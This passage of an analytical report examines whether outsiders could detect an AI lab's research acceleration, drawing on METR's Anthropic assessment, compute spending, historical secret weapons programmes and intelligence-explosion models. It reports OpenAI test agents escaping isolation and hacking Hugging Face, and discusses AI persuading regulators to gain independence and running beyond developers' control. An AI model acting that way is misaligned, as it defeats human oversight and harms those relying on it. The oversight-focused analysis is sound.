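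Neither statement reveals whether Anthropic's research compute had grown unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably had. Because AI makes chips for experiments more valuable, a sensible lab gives its researchers more of them. Tadepalli uses the same formula as the worked example earlier, in which progress equals labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by K and the lab responds by multiplying research compute by K too. Progress then becomes

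K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

times as fast. Measured in logarithms, labour contributes 55 percent of the speed-up and compute 45 percent. Applied to the 80 percent that METR credits to AI, this gives AI itself 44 percent of the acceleration and extra research compute 36 percent. The other 20 percent stays where METR left it.

To double the pace of progress while research compute stays on its old path, AI has to multiply research labour by about 3.5. If the lab also expands research compute, doubling both labour and compute is enough, but the lab then needs twice as many research chips as it would otherwise have had. The two cases would therefore look very different to an outside observer.

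Tadepalli assumes that the last extra chip costs no more than the first, which is probably false. The lab has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers, and each further step is likely to hurt more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports how steep the rise in cost would have to be. AI would get 80 percent of the credit that it shares with compute only if the cost of one more unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The division also depends on how much labour counts in the formula:

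| Assumption | AI's own share | Extra research compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 80% | not separated | 20% |
| Constant cost of compute, labour weight 0.55 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Cost rises 2.5-fold per doubling, labour weight 0.55 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Constant cost of compute, labour weight one third | 27% | 53% | 20% |

The last row uses a weight close to what Anthropic spends, since compute seems to take about two-thirds of its research budget.

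Market prices suggest that the cost rose, but by less than 2.5-fold. As noted earlier, rental prices rose about 30 percent, and the price of Anthropic's short-term compute rose perhaps 50 percent, while Anthropic's compute bill tripled. Still, taking a chip from a paying customer or delaying a training run could have cost the company much more than the chip's rental price.

Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli. One researcher said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code. If experiments and ideas are hard to substitute for each other, as that suggests, AI's part of the shared credit stays below 75 percent even when the cost of compute quadruples with each doubling. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was slow to move its chips. AI could keep 80 percent of the shared credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after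 a full year, which seems unlikely for a business that watches its compute so closely.

The disagreement may be partly about how to assign credit. METR could have credited AI with the results of the extra experiments, since nobody would have run them without AI. The choice matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the doubling must plausibly come from AI doing the research instead of from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Giving more credit to research compute therefore weakens the case that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Tadepalli thinks the result also strengthens the case for laws that limit research compute.

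Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the gain in labour needed to double the pace of capability progress if research compute stays on its previous trend. A model's capability depends on both training compute and software quality, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, which brings the estimate to about ten times. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but they reported it through emoji votes in Slack polls, which METR treats as very loose evidence.

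### What an outsider could have known, and when

In February Anthropic argued in a risk report that the danger from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found the evidence inadequate, although it accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. METR later estimated that progress had already been faster for several months.

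The first useful public number came in June, when Anthropic disclosed that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. In July Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). In Tadepalli's formula, doubling labour makes progress about 1.5 times as fast on unchanged compute. An outsider could have calculated this rough figure four months before METR published its own.

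Benchmark scores for released models were less helpful. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at those scores could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and that the underlying rate of progress hadn't changed, but this argument fails once unreleased models are included. Well-informed people also underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

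Anthropic's next risk report was public by 14 August. Its main point about speed, as relayed in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), was that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it also said the overall speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was defensible, but a reader couldn't have told from it whether the figure was 1.2, which would leave Anthropic plenty of time before it reached its threshold of two, or 1.97, which would leave almost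 none.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. A lab working at twice its old pace would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

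Public estimates rose gradually in between. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the company's new measurements on 17 September, five days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Mowshowitz traces later estimates through the documents that accompany new models, from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 and then METR's 1.9. Anthropic also told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

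Someone who followed all this would have known by the autumn that research at Anthropic was speeding up, and roughly by how much. But Anthropic produced nearly every number and chose when to release it. The one exception, Kwa's estimate, started from Anthropic's own count.

### Whether chips, power or money would have shown it

Construction could not have revealed this acceleration. Large AI data centres take more than a year to build, so work on most of those that opened by October 2026 began before progress sped up in October 2025. Existing buildings that Anthropic rented, such as Colossus 1, would have looked the same from above.

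Spending could respond faster. You puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023, and Epoch AI's figures for 2025 add up to about $6.8 billion, so spending grew just under fourfold a year. At fourfold growth, the bill for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $7.5 billion. It was nearly $10 billion, about 30 percent more.

An observer could have noticed that gap, but could easily have attributed it to Anthropic's revenue growth, which was much faster still. The trend is also uncertain because it depends on a company projection for 2025.

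The gap is also small for Tadepalli's argument. Suppose research would normally take 60 percent of the compute bill. Doubling research compute without taking any from customers would then put the whole bill 60 percent above trend, twice the actual gap. If the entire excess had gone to research, research compute would have been 50 percent above its old path, enough to make progress about 20 percent faster according to the formula.

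The split that Anthropic disclosed for the first half of the year points the same way. Monthly spending on research compute was about 3.2 times its 2025 average, roughly a fifth above the 2.7 times that steady fourfold growth would have produced. This fits a moderate expansion better than a doubling. However, the accounts count both experiments and final training as research, so they would not show whether the company moved chips from final training to experiments. The figures also stop in June, while METR's estimate of AI's share is for October.

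Outsiders saw that split only when Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, about a year after the acceleration began and ten days before METR's assessment. Once METR's result was out, an analyst could have gone back through the accounts and found numbers consistent with it. Before then, the analyst could reasonably have explained the same numbers by Anthropic having more customers than it could serve.

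Lenders and chip suppliers had some of the information sooner. But they too would have seen a fast-growing customer ordering more, while the part of the change METR considers most important was in how researchers worked.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

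If both accounts are right, an observer looking for self-improvement through unusual demand for compute would have wrongly picked DeepMind over Anthropic. DeepMind used more compute to beat its trend and reported no speed-up from AI. At Anthropic, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and gave AI most of the credit. The comparison is rough because each lab uses its own index, and nobody had examined DeepMind the way METR examined Anthropic.

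DeepMind's account also changed quickly. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The lab may have sped up since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term for something looser than what the October report measured. An outsider with figures for Google's chips couldn't have told which, because even the share of those chips that DeepMind uses is uncertain by more than a factor of two.

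OpenAI's September account is strongest on activity, such as the hours its agents work and the number of experiments its researchers run. Counting experiments is a better measure of progress than counting lines of code, but people can run many experiments and learn little. OpenAI's compute had also grown, so the account doesn't settle how much of the extra work was due to agents and how much to chips, which METR and Tadepalli disagree about.

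### Assessors who stay

METR produced one estimate in eleven weeks. Someone needs to repeat the measurement, because a lab's pace might double again within months. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outsiders stay. Anthropic said in September that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published measurements, including how it divides its compute.

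In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access like an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

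These people could find out what the chips are for, which no supplier, lender or satellite company can. It is less certain that a lab will let them. During the autumn assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between safety work and improving its models' capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That left the public with the compute allocation figures Anthropic had published in September and no outside confirmation of the split.

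Bank examiners get their access from the law, and a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings. METR has no such backing, and it acknowledges that criticising a lab's redactions could affect its future access. One member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR depends on donations and takes no payment from the labs. METR does use free access to their models.

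METR may disclose that a lab has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, a protection that would be useful in any such arrangement. That is how readers know that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence about its acceleration. An official with legal powers could then demand the removed evidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena it. A delay is harder for outsiders to deal with, because they don't know there is anything to ask for until the assessors publish.

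## How well resource use exposed earlier secret programmes

METR could estimate Anthropic's speed-up because the company gave it access. Governments watching a secret weapons programme rarely get such access, so they have had to judge the programme by its buildings, electricity use and staff. Historians and inspectors have since documented three very large programmes in enough detail to compare what outsiders noticed with what was happening inside.

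### Oak Ridge and its electricity

A uranium bomb needs a much higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. During the Second World War the United States separated this isotope at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly with electromagnets at the Y-12 plant. Kenneth Nichols, the army's district engineer, later wrote that Oak Ridge had used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the country. If so, anyone with the national electricity statistics could have noticed the demand.

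Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found the figure badly wrong. In August 1945, the peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.9 percent of the roughly 22,700 million the country generated. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the regional utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority. The site could draw up to 310 megawatts (MW), about 12 percent of the utility's 2,507 MW capacity.

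The demand was therefore obvious to the utility but barely showed in national figures. Even someone who followed the utility closely could have attributed its growth to the booming war economy. Its capacity grew by 1,014 MW between November 1942 and August 1945, and more than two-thirds of that increase was left for other customers.

The workforce was harder to overlook. Planners expected Oak Ridge to have 30,000 residents, but by 1945 it had 75,000 and was the fifth-largest city in Tennessee, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN*. Neighbours knew that something enormous was going on, but not what it was.

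In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wasteful war spending, began looking into another of the Manhattan Project's giant plants, in Washington State. He let the matter drop after the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told him the plant was part of an important secret. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The Soviet Union knew much more by then because it had spies inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at the Los Alamos laboratory.

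Senator Truman had noticed the Manhattan Project's spending and had the authority to investigate it. He stopped because he trusted Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who asked him to. A government that regards a leading AI lab as a national asset might be just as easy to reassure.

### Iraq's copy of an old method

Iraq began exploring the same electromagnetic method in 1982. Davis and Kay, who were among the United Nations inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the whole nuclear programme cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years and employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, the main building measured about 80 by 120 metres and the site had a 175 MW substation, not far short of the 200 MW available to Y-12. Iraq was building an identical plant at Ash Sharqat.

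According to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had always assumed that satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal such a large and power-hungry technology early on. They also thought nobody would choose it, since the United States had abandoned it soon after the Second World War.

During the Gulf War, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a missile factory or a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges, a method it did not use. Then an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. That reaction convinced the coalition that the site mattered, and it destroyed the plant in large air raids before it understood what the plant was for.

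The first inspectors arrived in May 1991 and ruled out missiles and centrifuges. The amount of power and the layout of the building pointed to electromagnetic separation, so the electricity supply was a useful clue to people who could go inside. During their visit, an Iraqi defector came forward and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge project of exactly this kind. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made the puzzle much easier to solve. In late June, inspectors photographed about 100 trucks carrying equipment away from a military compound, and Iraq then declared its enrichment work.

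Iraq still denied designing a bomb. In September inspectors found weapon-design reports in one Baghdad building and, the next day, purchasing and staff records in another. A Pentagon official quoted in *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* said a recent defector had identified the building and the room. The building was across the street from hotels the inspectors had been using for months. The inspectors eventually took some 70,000 pages out of the country.

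It took nine years and a war to expose Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Inspectors estimated that Iraq was then 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

Outsiders also had an outdated idea of what the equipment could do. Iraqi engineers had added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted controls, and they designed the machines to run 55 percent of the time. Davis and Kay think that overlooking such gains was an important reason why experts underestimated the method. Iraq had only partly achieved these gains when the bombing began, with just 8 of a planned 70 machines operating and one of those running only 15 to 25 percent of the time. But an observer of an AI lab could make the same mistake by counting its chips correctly and assuming they produce as much research as they did last year.

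Suppliers gave little warning. Companies in countries including Germany, Switzerland, the United States and Japan had made equipment that ended up in Iraq's programme, and much of it had ordinary industrial uses. An inspection report concluded that some manufacturers may not have known Iraq was the customer, although the middlemen certainly did. Davis and Kay leave open whether the size of Iraq's purchases should have made intelligence agencies suspicious.

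The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had been visiting Iraq's main research site while Iraq developed several generations of the separation equipment there. But the inspectors' job was to account for the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The agency could have asked for a special inspection but never did, and no other country asked it to.

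### Sixty-five thousand people

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear Blindness* (Christopher Davis, 1999) counts 52 Biopreparat sites, which probably employed at least 50,000 people at their peak, and puts the staff at military sites at about 15,000. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), Smithson also puts the total at about 65,000, although she thinks only about 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff worked on weapons.

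This was more than twice Iraq's nuclear workforce, but the programme was much harder to recognise. Smithson explains that such sites have few distinctive features when seen from above, and that their fermenters can also make medicines or dairy products. The programme didn't need a giant substation, and it was cheap compared with nuclear weapons.

Outsiders got their best clue from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the first report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés. As more details emerged, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site. They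 had held this evidence for months but understood it only after people had told them what to look for.

Even then they disagreed about what it meant. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, from a March 1980 file, records that a committee of intelligence analysts saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site, while the department thought the accident had involved weapons stocks but found too little evidence of current production. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had consulted, found that explanation plausible and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

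By then the US Defense Intelligence Agency had argued directly from resources. Its *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) concluded that the "size and scope" of Soviet work went far beyond what defence or peaceful research could justify. This was correct, and Wampler and Blanton judge that American allegations in this period understated the programme. But the same booklet accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. That charge later proved unsubstantiated, and it probably made sceptics like Meselson slower to believe the rest.

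The argument ended because insiders talked. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and in February 1992, some 18 years after Biopreparat was created, President Boris Yeltsin told President Bush that the accusations were true. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) notes that what is publicly known about the programme came from people who had worked in its civilian part.

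Experts who agreed that anthrax had escaped still disagreed about how much. After visiting Sverdlovsk, Meselson accepted that the spores had come from the military site but estimated the release at no more than a gram, which defensive research could explain. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put it at up to 10 kilograms, which would mean large-scale production. The two upper limits differed by a factor of 10,000, so each side could keep its own view of the site's purpose.

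Western governments had also stopped paying people to look for such programmes. *Nuclear Blindness* describes how, after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, intelligence desks closed and specialists retired or moved to other work. This made even a programme of sixty-five thousand people easier to miss.

### When measuring worked

People and documents revealed the purpose of each of these programmes, and the scale of the resources was never enough to establish it. Observers noticed Oak Ridge and Tarmiya but either didn't pursue the matter or guessed wrong, and they never recognised many of the Soviet sites. Physical evidence was most useful for confirming what an informant had said or for choosing where to send inspectors.

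*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a broader review of nuclear agreements, partly supports this. It finds that the IAEA's standard checks missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it was using special powers granted after the war. This doesn't prove that informants are more effective than physical evidence, because an intelligence tip can come from a satellite image or a record of purchases.

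North Korea is the best example of measurement alone exposing concealment. When inspectors first checked its declared nuclear material, they found that it had processed more plutonium than it had admitted. They had a declared figure to test, access to the site, and a substance they could measure. Officials could test a lab's compute figures in a similar way, but a lab whose AI was rapidly improving itself might report accurate figures, leaving no discrepancy to find.

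The failure in Iraq led governments to strengthen the rules. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, countries must declare more of their nuclear activities, and inspectors can ask to visit undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but it has hardly been tested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme under it.

### How far the comparison goes

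Three programmes are too few to give a detection rate, and all three eventually came to light. Counting any that stayed secret would make outsiders' record look worse. On the other hand, officials may have spotted some projects early and stopped them quietly, so that they never became widely known. Fear of discovery can also affect how a programme is run without exposing it. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected another enrichment method partly because buying the supplies might attract attention.

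States can also keep people quiet in ways that companies can't. Smithson describes Soviet scientists who objected to their work but believed they couldn't safely leave, and who had no free press or independent legislature to turn to. An AI researcher can resign, join a rival or speak to a journalist. If people are the best source of information, an AI lab should be easier to learn about than Biopreparat was, at least while its research still needs many people.

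The secret is different, too. Iraq and the Soviet Union hid the existence of their weapons programmes, whereas the leading AI labs are open about automating research. Outsiders don't know how fast that work is going, which is closer to the question that experts got wrong about Iraq's machines.

Baker points out that the supply chain for advanced chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium, so the chips should be easier to count. Working out what they are used for is harder, because AI has no obvious equivalent to the particles that uranium enrichment for weapons scatters, which inspectors can detect some distance away. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can check physical measurements against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from an AI system before they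 happen.

An AI lab also has a better innocent explanation for its resource use than any of these programmes had. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site, and it served mainly as cover. Anthropic has real customers, so someone who attributed a new data centre to customer demand might well be right.

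## Whether a warning would come in time

Western governments had nine years to notice Iraq's nuclear programme and about twice as long to recognise Biopreparat. An AI lab whose research was speeding up might leave outsiders only months. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the research accelerates and how long it takes for accounts and reports to come out and for officials to act.

### How long an explosion might last

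Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would speed up tenfold in the first year and a half after full automation, but the speed-up would start slowly. Software quality would at first take 4.5 months to double, roughly the recent pace, and later doublings would get shorter gradually. The pace of progress would take just over a year to triple, then about four months to triple again. After six months, research would be about 30 percent faster, which good hiring might also explain.

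In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate a more abrupt start, in a lab whose stock of chips never grows. The lab switches on AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It then speeds up or slows down, depending on the returns to research effort and on how much room software has left to improve.

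They ran this model many times with different assumptions, and counted the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate. These are the shares of runs that reached each level:

| Progress made | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forty-three percent of runs did not make three years of progress within one year. Of the runs that did, about seven in ten needed only four months.

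Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much trust in its exact numbers. The model assumes that the lab never pauses to understand its new systems, check their safety or consult its lawyers. The broad result also holds in a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. That version is closer to what METR found at Anthropic, and it would give outsiders more time to notice.

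Forecasts also disagree about when full automation will arrive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and gives late 2032 as its median date. According to the paper, changing a single input in the AI Futures Project's more detailed *AI Futures Model* (2025) could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Chan and colleagues think full automation of AI research within a few years is a serious possibility. A later date would give governments more time to prepare, but it wouldn't slow the explosion once it began.

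### Two cases on one timeline

Suppose a lab fully automates its research on the first day of a quarter, and its compute then grows tenfold a year instead of fourfold. This assumption makes the change easier for outsiders to notice, because a lab that relied on its existing chips might not change its spending at all.

In the slow case, research follows Chan and colleagues' calculation. In the fast case, the lab makes three years of progress in four months, which averages nine times today's pace. The last two columns show how many months of ordinary progress the lab has made by each date. These columns are only roughly comparable, because Chan and colleagues count only software progress, while Davidson and Houlden also count the progress that normally comes from more chips.

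| Months since the start | What happens outside the lab | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | California has a quarterly risk summary; METR publishes an assessment it began on the first day; chips ordered that day start work, at the earliest | 3 | 27 |
| 4.5 | The first quarterly accounts show compute spending 13 percent above its old trend | 4.5 | over 36 |
| 7.5 | The second accounts show it 42 percent above trend | 8 | over 36 |
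| 12 | A state law passed on the first day takes effect, if it takes as long as New York's RAISE Act | 17 | over 36 |
| 16 | A data centre begun on the first day opens its first building, if work goes as fast as at Abilene | 31 | over 36 |
| 17 | Research in the slow case is close to ten times today's pace | 38 | over 36 |

In the fast case, the accounts come out after the lab has made its three years of progress. Even an assessor who started work on the first day would publish only after the lab had made more than two years of that progress. Only someone already inside the lab, with a duty to report at once, could give a useful warning.

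In the slow case, outsiders have a real chance of getting a warning in time. The first set of accounts wouldn't help much, because a customer boom can also raise spending, as it did when it pushed Anthropic's 18 percent above trend in the second quarter of 2026. The second set would look much more unusual, and by then the lab would have made only as much progress as it ordinarily makes in about eight months. Officials would then have more than nine months before research became ten times as fast.

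That is long enough to question a lab and inspect its records, but perhaps not to pass a law. The federal bill that would let the Department of Energy test advanced models had been in Congress for about 15 months by December 2026. Officials move much faster when they already have the legal authority. The Commerce Department's rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect three days after the department filed it, and a US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within days. But a court can issue one only if someone brings a legal claim, and speeding up AI research is legal.

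Chip makers would see extra orders well before the financial accounts came out, but would struggle to distinguish them from other orders in a fast-growing market. New building work would come too late to provide a warning.

### Software, chips and factories

The timeline looks different if the lab needs better chips or more factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI can improve its own software, it can design better chips, and, with robots, it can build more chips. Forethought expects them to start in that order and to add to one another, which gives three types of explosion:

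| Type | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI labs | About three months to train a new model, less to improve an existing one | Possibly no new equipment |
| AI-technology | Also research at chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips | New chip designs, changes at the factories, large deliveries |
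| Full-stack | Also mining, construction and running the factories | Years to build chip factories | Factories, mines and power plants in several countries |

More people have to cooperate at each stage. A software explosion could happen inside one American company. Better chips would involve firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, any of which could ask questions or refuse an order. A full-stack explosion would need much of an industrial economy, and would probably involve China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly.

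But chip research is less visible than chip production. Designing a chip is office work, and a factory can often start making a new design without delay. Counting factories would miss improvements in design, just as counting buildings at Google's Omaha site misses the better chips inside.

The hidden part would therefore probably come first, so the amount of warning depends heavily on how far software can go by itself. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which a rapid software explosion fades after improving efficiency about a thousandfold, or roughly three years of progress at recent rates. Further gains then have to wait for chips and factories. Outsiders would miss the first jump but see a long build-up before AI became vastly better than people. In a "gradual" scenario, software and chip design never accelerate by themselves, and outsiders could watch almost the whole process.

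The "rapid" scenario is much worse for outsiders. In it, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds quicker ways to make chips and build factories. Outsiders would see the construction only after the lab had AI far beyond anything it had released.

Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 percent with software alone, 75 percent with chip technology added and 90 percent with all three loops. These are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict. On these estimates, if an explosion happens at all, there is a good chance it will eventually need visible industry. An outsider can't tell from them how capable the lab's AI will be by then.

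### Whether software alone could make a lab independent

Davidson and Houlden, using a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggest that a lab that made six years of progress on its existing chips might go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts to 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. Such a workforce could earn money in new businesses, so the lab might no longer need its present customers or investors. Chan and colleagues also warn that people with secret access to advanced AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers. A lab that could reliably persuade utilities and regulators not to act against it would be nearly independent, even if it owned no power plants.

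The argument against this is mostly physical. Forethought expects the owners of existing chips and algorithms to control a software explosion, but a lab often owns only the algorithms. Oracle owns the chips OpenAI uses at Abilene and could turn them off. A lab would still need electricity, cooling and spare parts however good its software became. It would have to build things to replace its suppliers, and Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI may have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and permits.

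The physical argument seems stronger for an explosion that lasts only a few months, because nobody could build a chip industry in that time. The lab would probably still depend afterward on suppliers who could stop it. But it might not have asked them for anything unusual, so they would have to learn from someone else that there was a reason to stop it. They would also have to resist the lab's attempts to dissuade them, and nobody knows how persuasive its AI would be.

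Turning off a lab's chips stops only the AI running on them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test gained internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep running on computers their developers don't control. In that case, a supplier could not stop them by cutting off the lab.

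### How soon an observer could be sure

Even with perfect information, it takes time to tell an acceleration from a lucky run of discoveries. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much. It turns Chan and colleagues' smooth curve into separate improvements that arrive at random, and imagines an observer who sees each one as it happens. The observer already knows the normal rate of discovery and how quickly it would rise in an explosion, and has to decide whether an explosion is under way with no more than a 5 percent chance of error either way.

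| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decide | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

"Time left" is measured to the point where the equations give infinite progress. Nobody expects infinite progress, so that point marks where the model breaks down. The comparison between the rows is more useful. It shows that a trend appears early if progress consists of many small steps, but that an observer can be confident only near the end if progress comes in a few big jumps.

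Real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, without having proved it, that an observer who didn't know the normal rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. That would cut the time left from ten months to about seven and a half if each improvement were 1 percent, and from seven weeks to about two if each were a doubling. The public mostly sees finished models, each of which combines many improvements, and can't learn more from them than from a full record of those improvements.

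The same paper estimates when a year-long response would have to start. If improvements come as doublings, officials who want a 95 percent chance of finishing in time have to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' calculation begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months. On these assumptions, the response has to start before full automation, and so before anyone can be sure that an explosion is coming.

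### What false alarms would cost

Acting on weaker evidence means accepting more false alarms. Suppose officials test five labs every month, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. They would get an average of three false alarms a year. If there were a 10 percent chance that rapid self-improvement began at one of the labs that year, and the test never missed it, only about one alarm in 31 would be real.

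The 10 percent figure is invented, but forecasters have given similar figures for a related question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI would soon make six years of progress in two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 percent, and skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent. They answered before METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been, so they might give higher figures now. Even at 20 percent a year, only about one alarm in 16 would be real.

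Combining different kinds of evidence helps more than making one test stricter. If officials raised an alarm only when compute spending and AI's share of the research both looked abnormal, and each measure independently gave a false signal 5 percent of the time, they would get one false alarm every six or seven years. Chip orders would be a poor measure to combine with spending, because a boom in customer demand raises both, whereas it needn't change AI's share of the research.

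However, outsiders can't measure AI's share of the research from chips or financial accounts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this share the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains. They want labs to track it in a standard way, and consider estimates from indirect signs far less reliable.

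The harm from a false alarm depends on what officials do next. A question to the lab takes a few days of staff time. If a lab spends $10 billion a quarter on compute and 70 percent of that goes to research, which is roughly Anthropic's situation, pausing research for two weeks leaves about $1.1 billion of compute idle. It also gives rivals two weeks to catch up. Officials who paused research three times in a year over false alarms would struggle to justify a fourth pause, even if the fourth alarm was real.

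### Who could act, and what they could agree beforehand

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. California receives the labs' risk summaries but has little power over the pace of research. The European Commission has stronger powers, but they may not cover a model used only in the United States. METR can't order a lab to stop. Data-centre operators could shut down the chips within minutes, but nobody is required to warn them.

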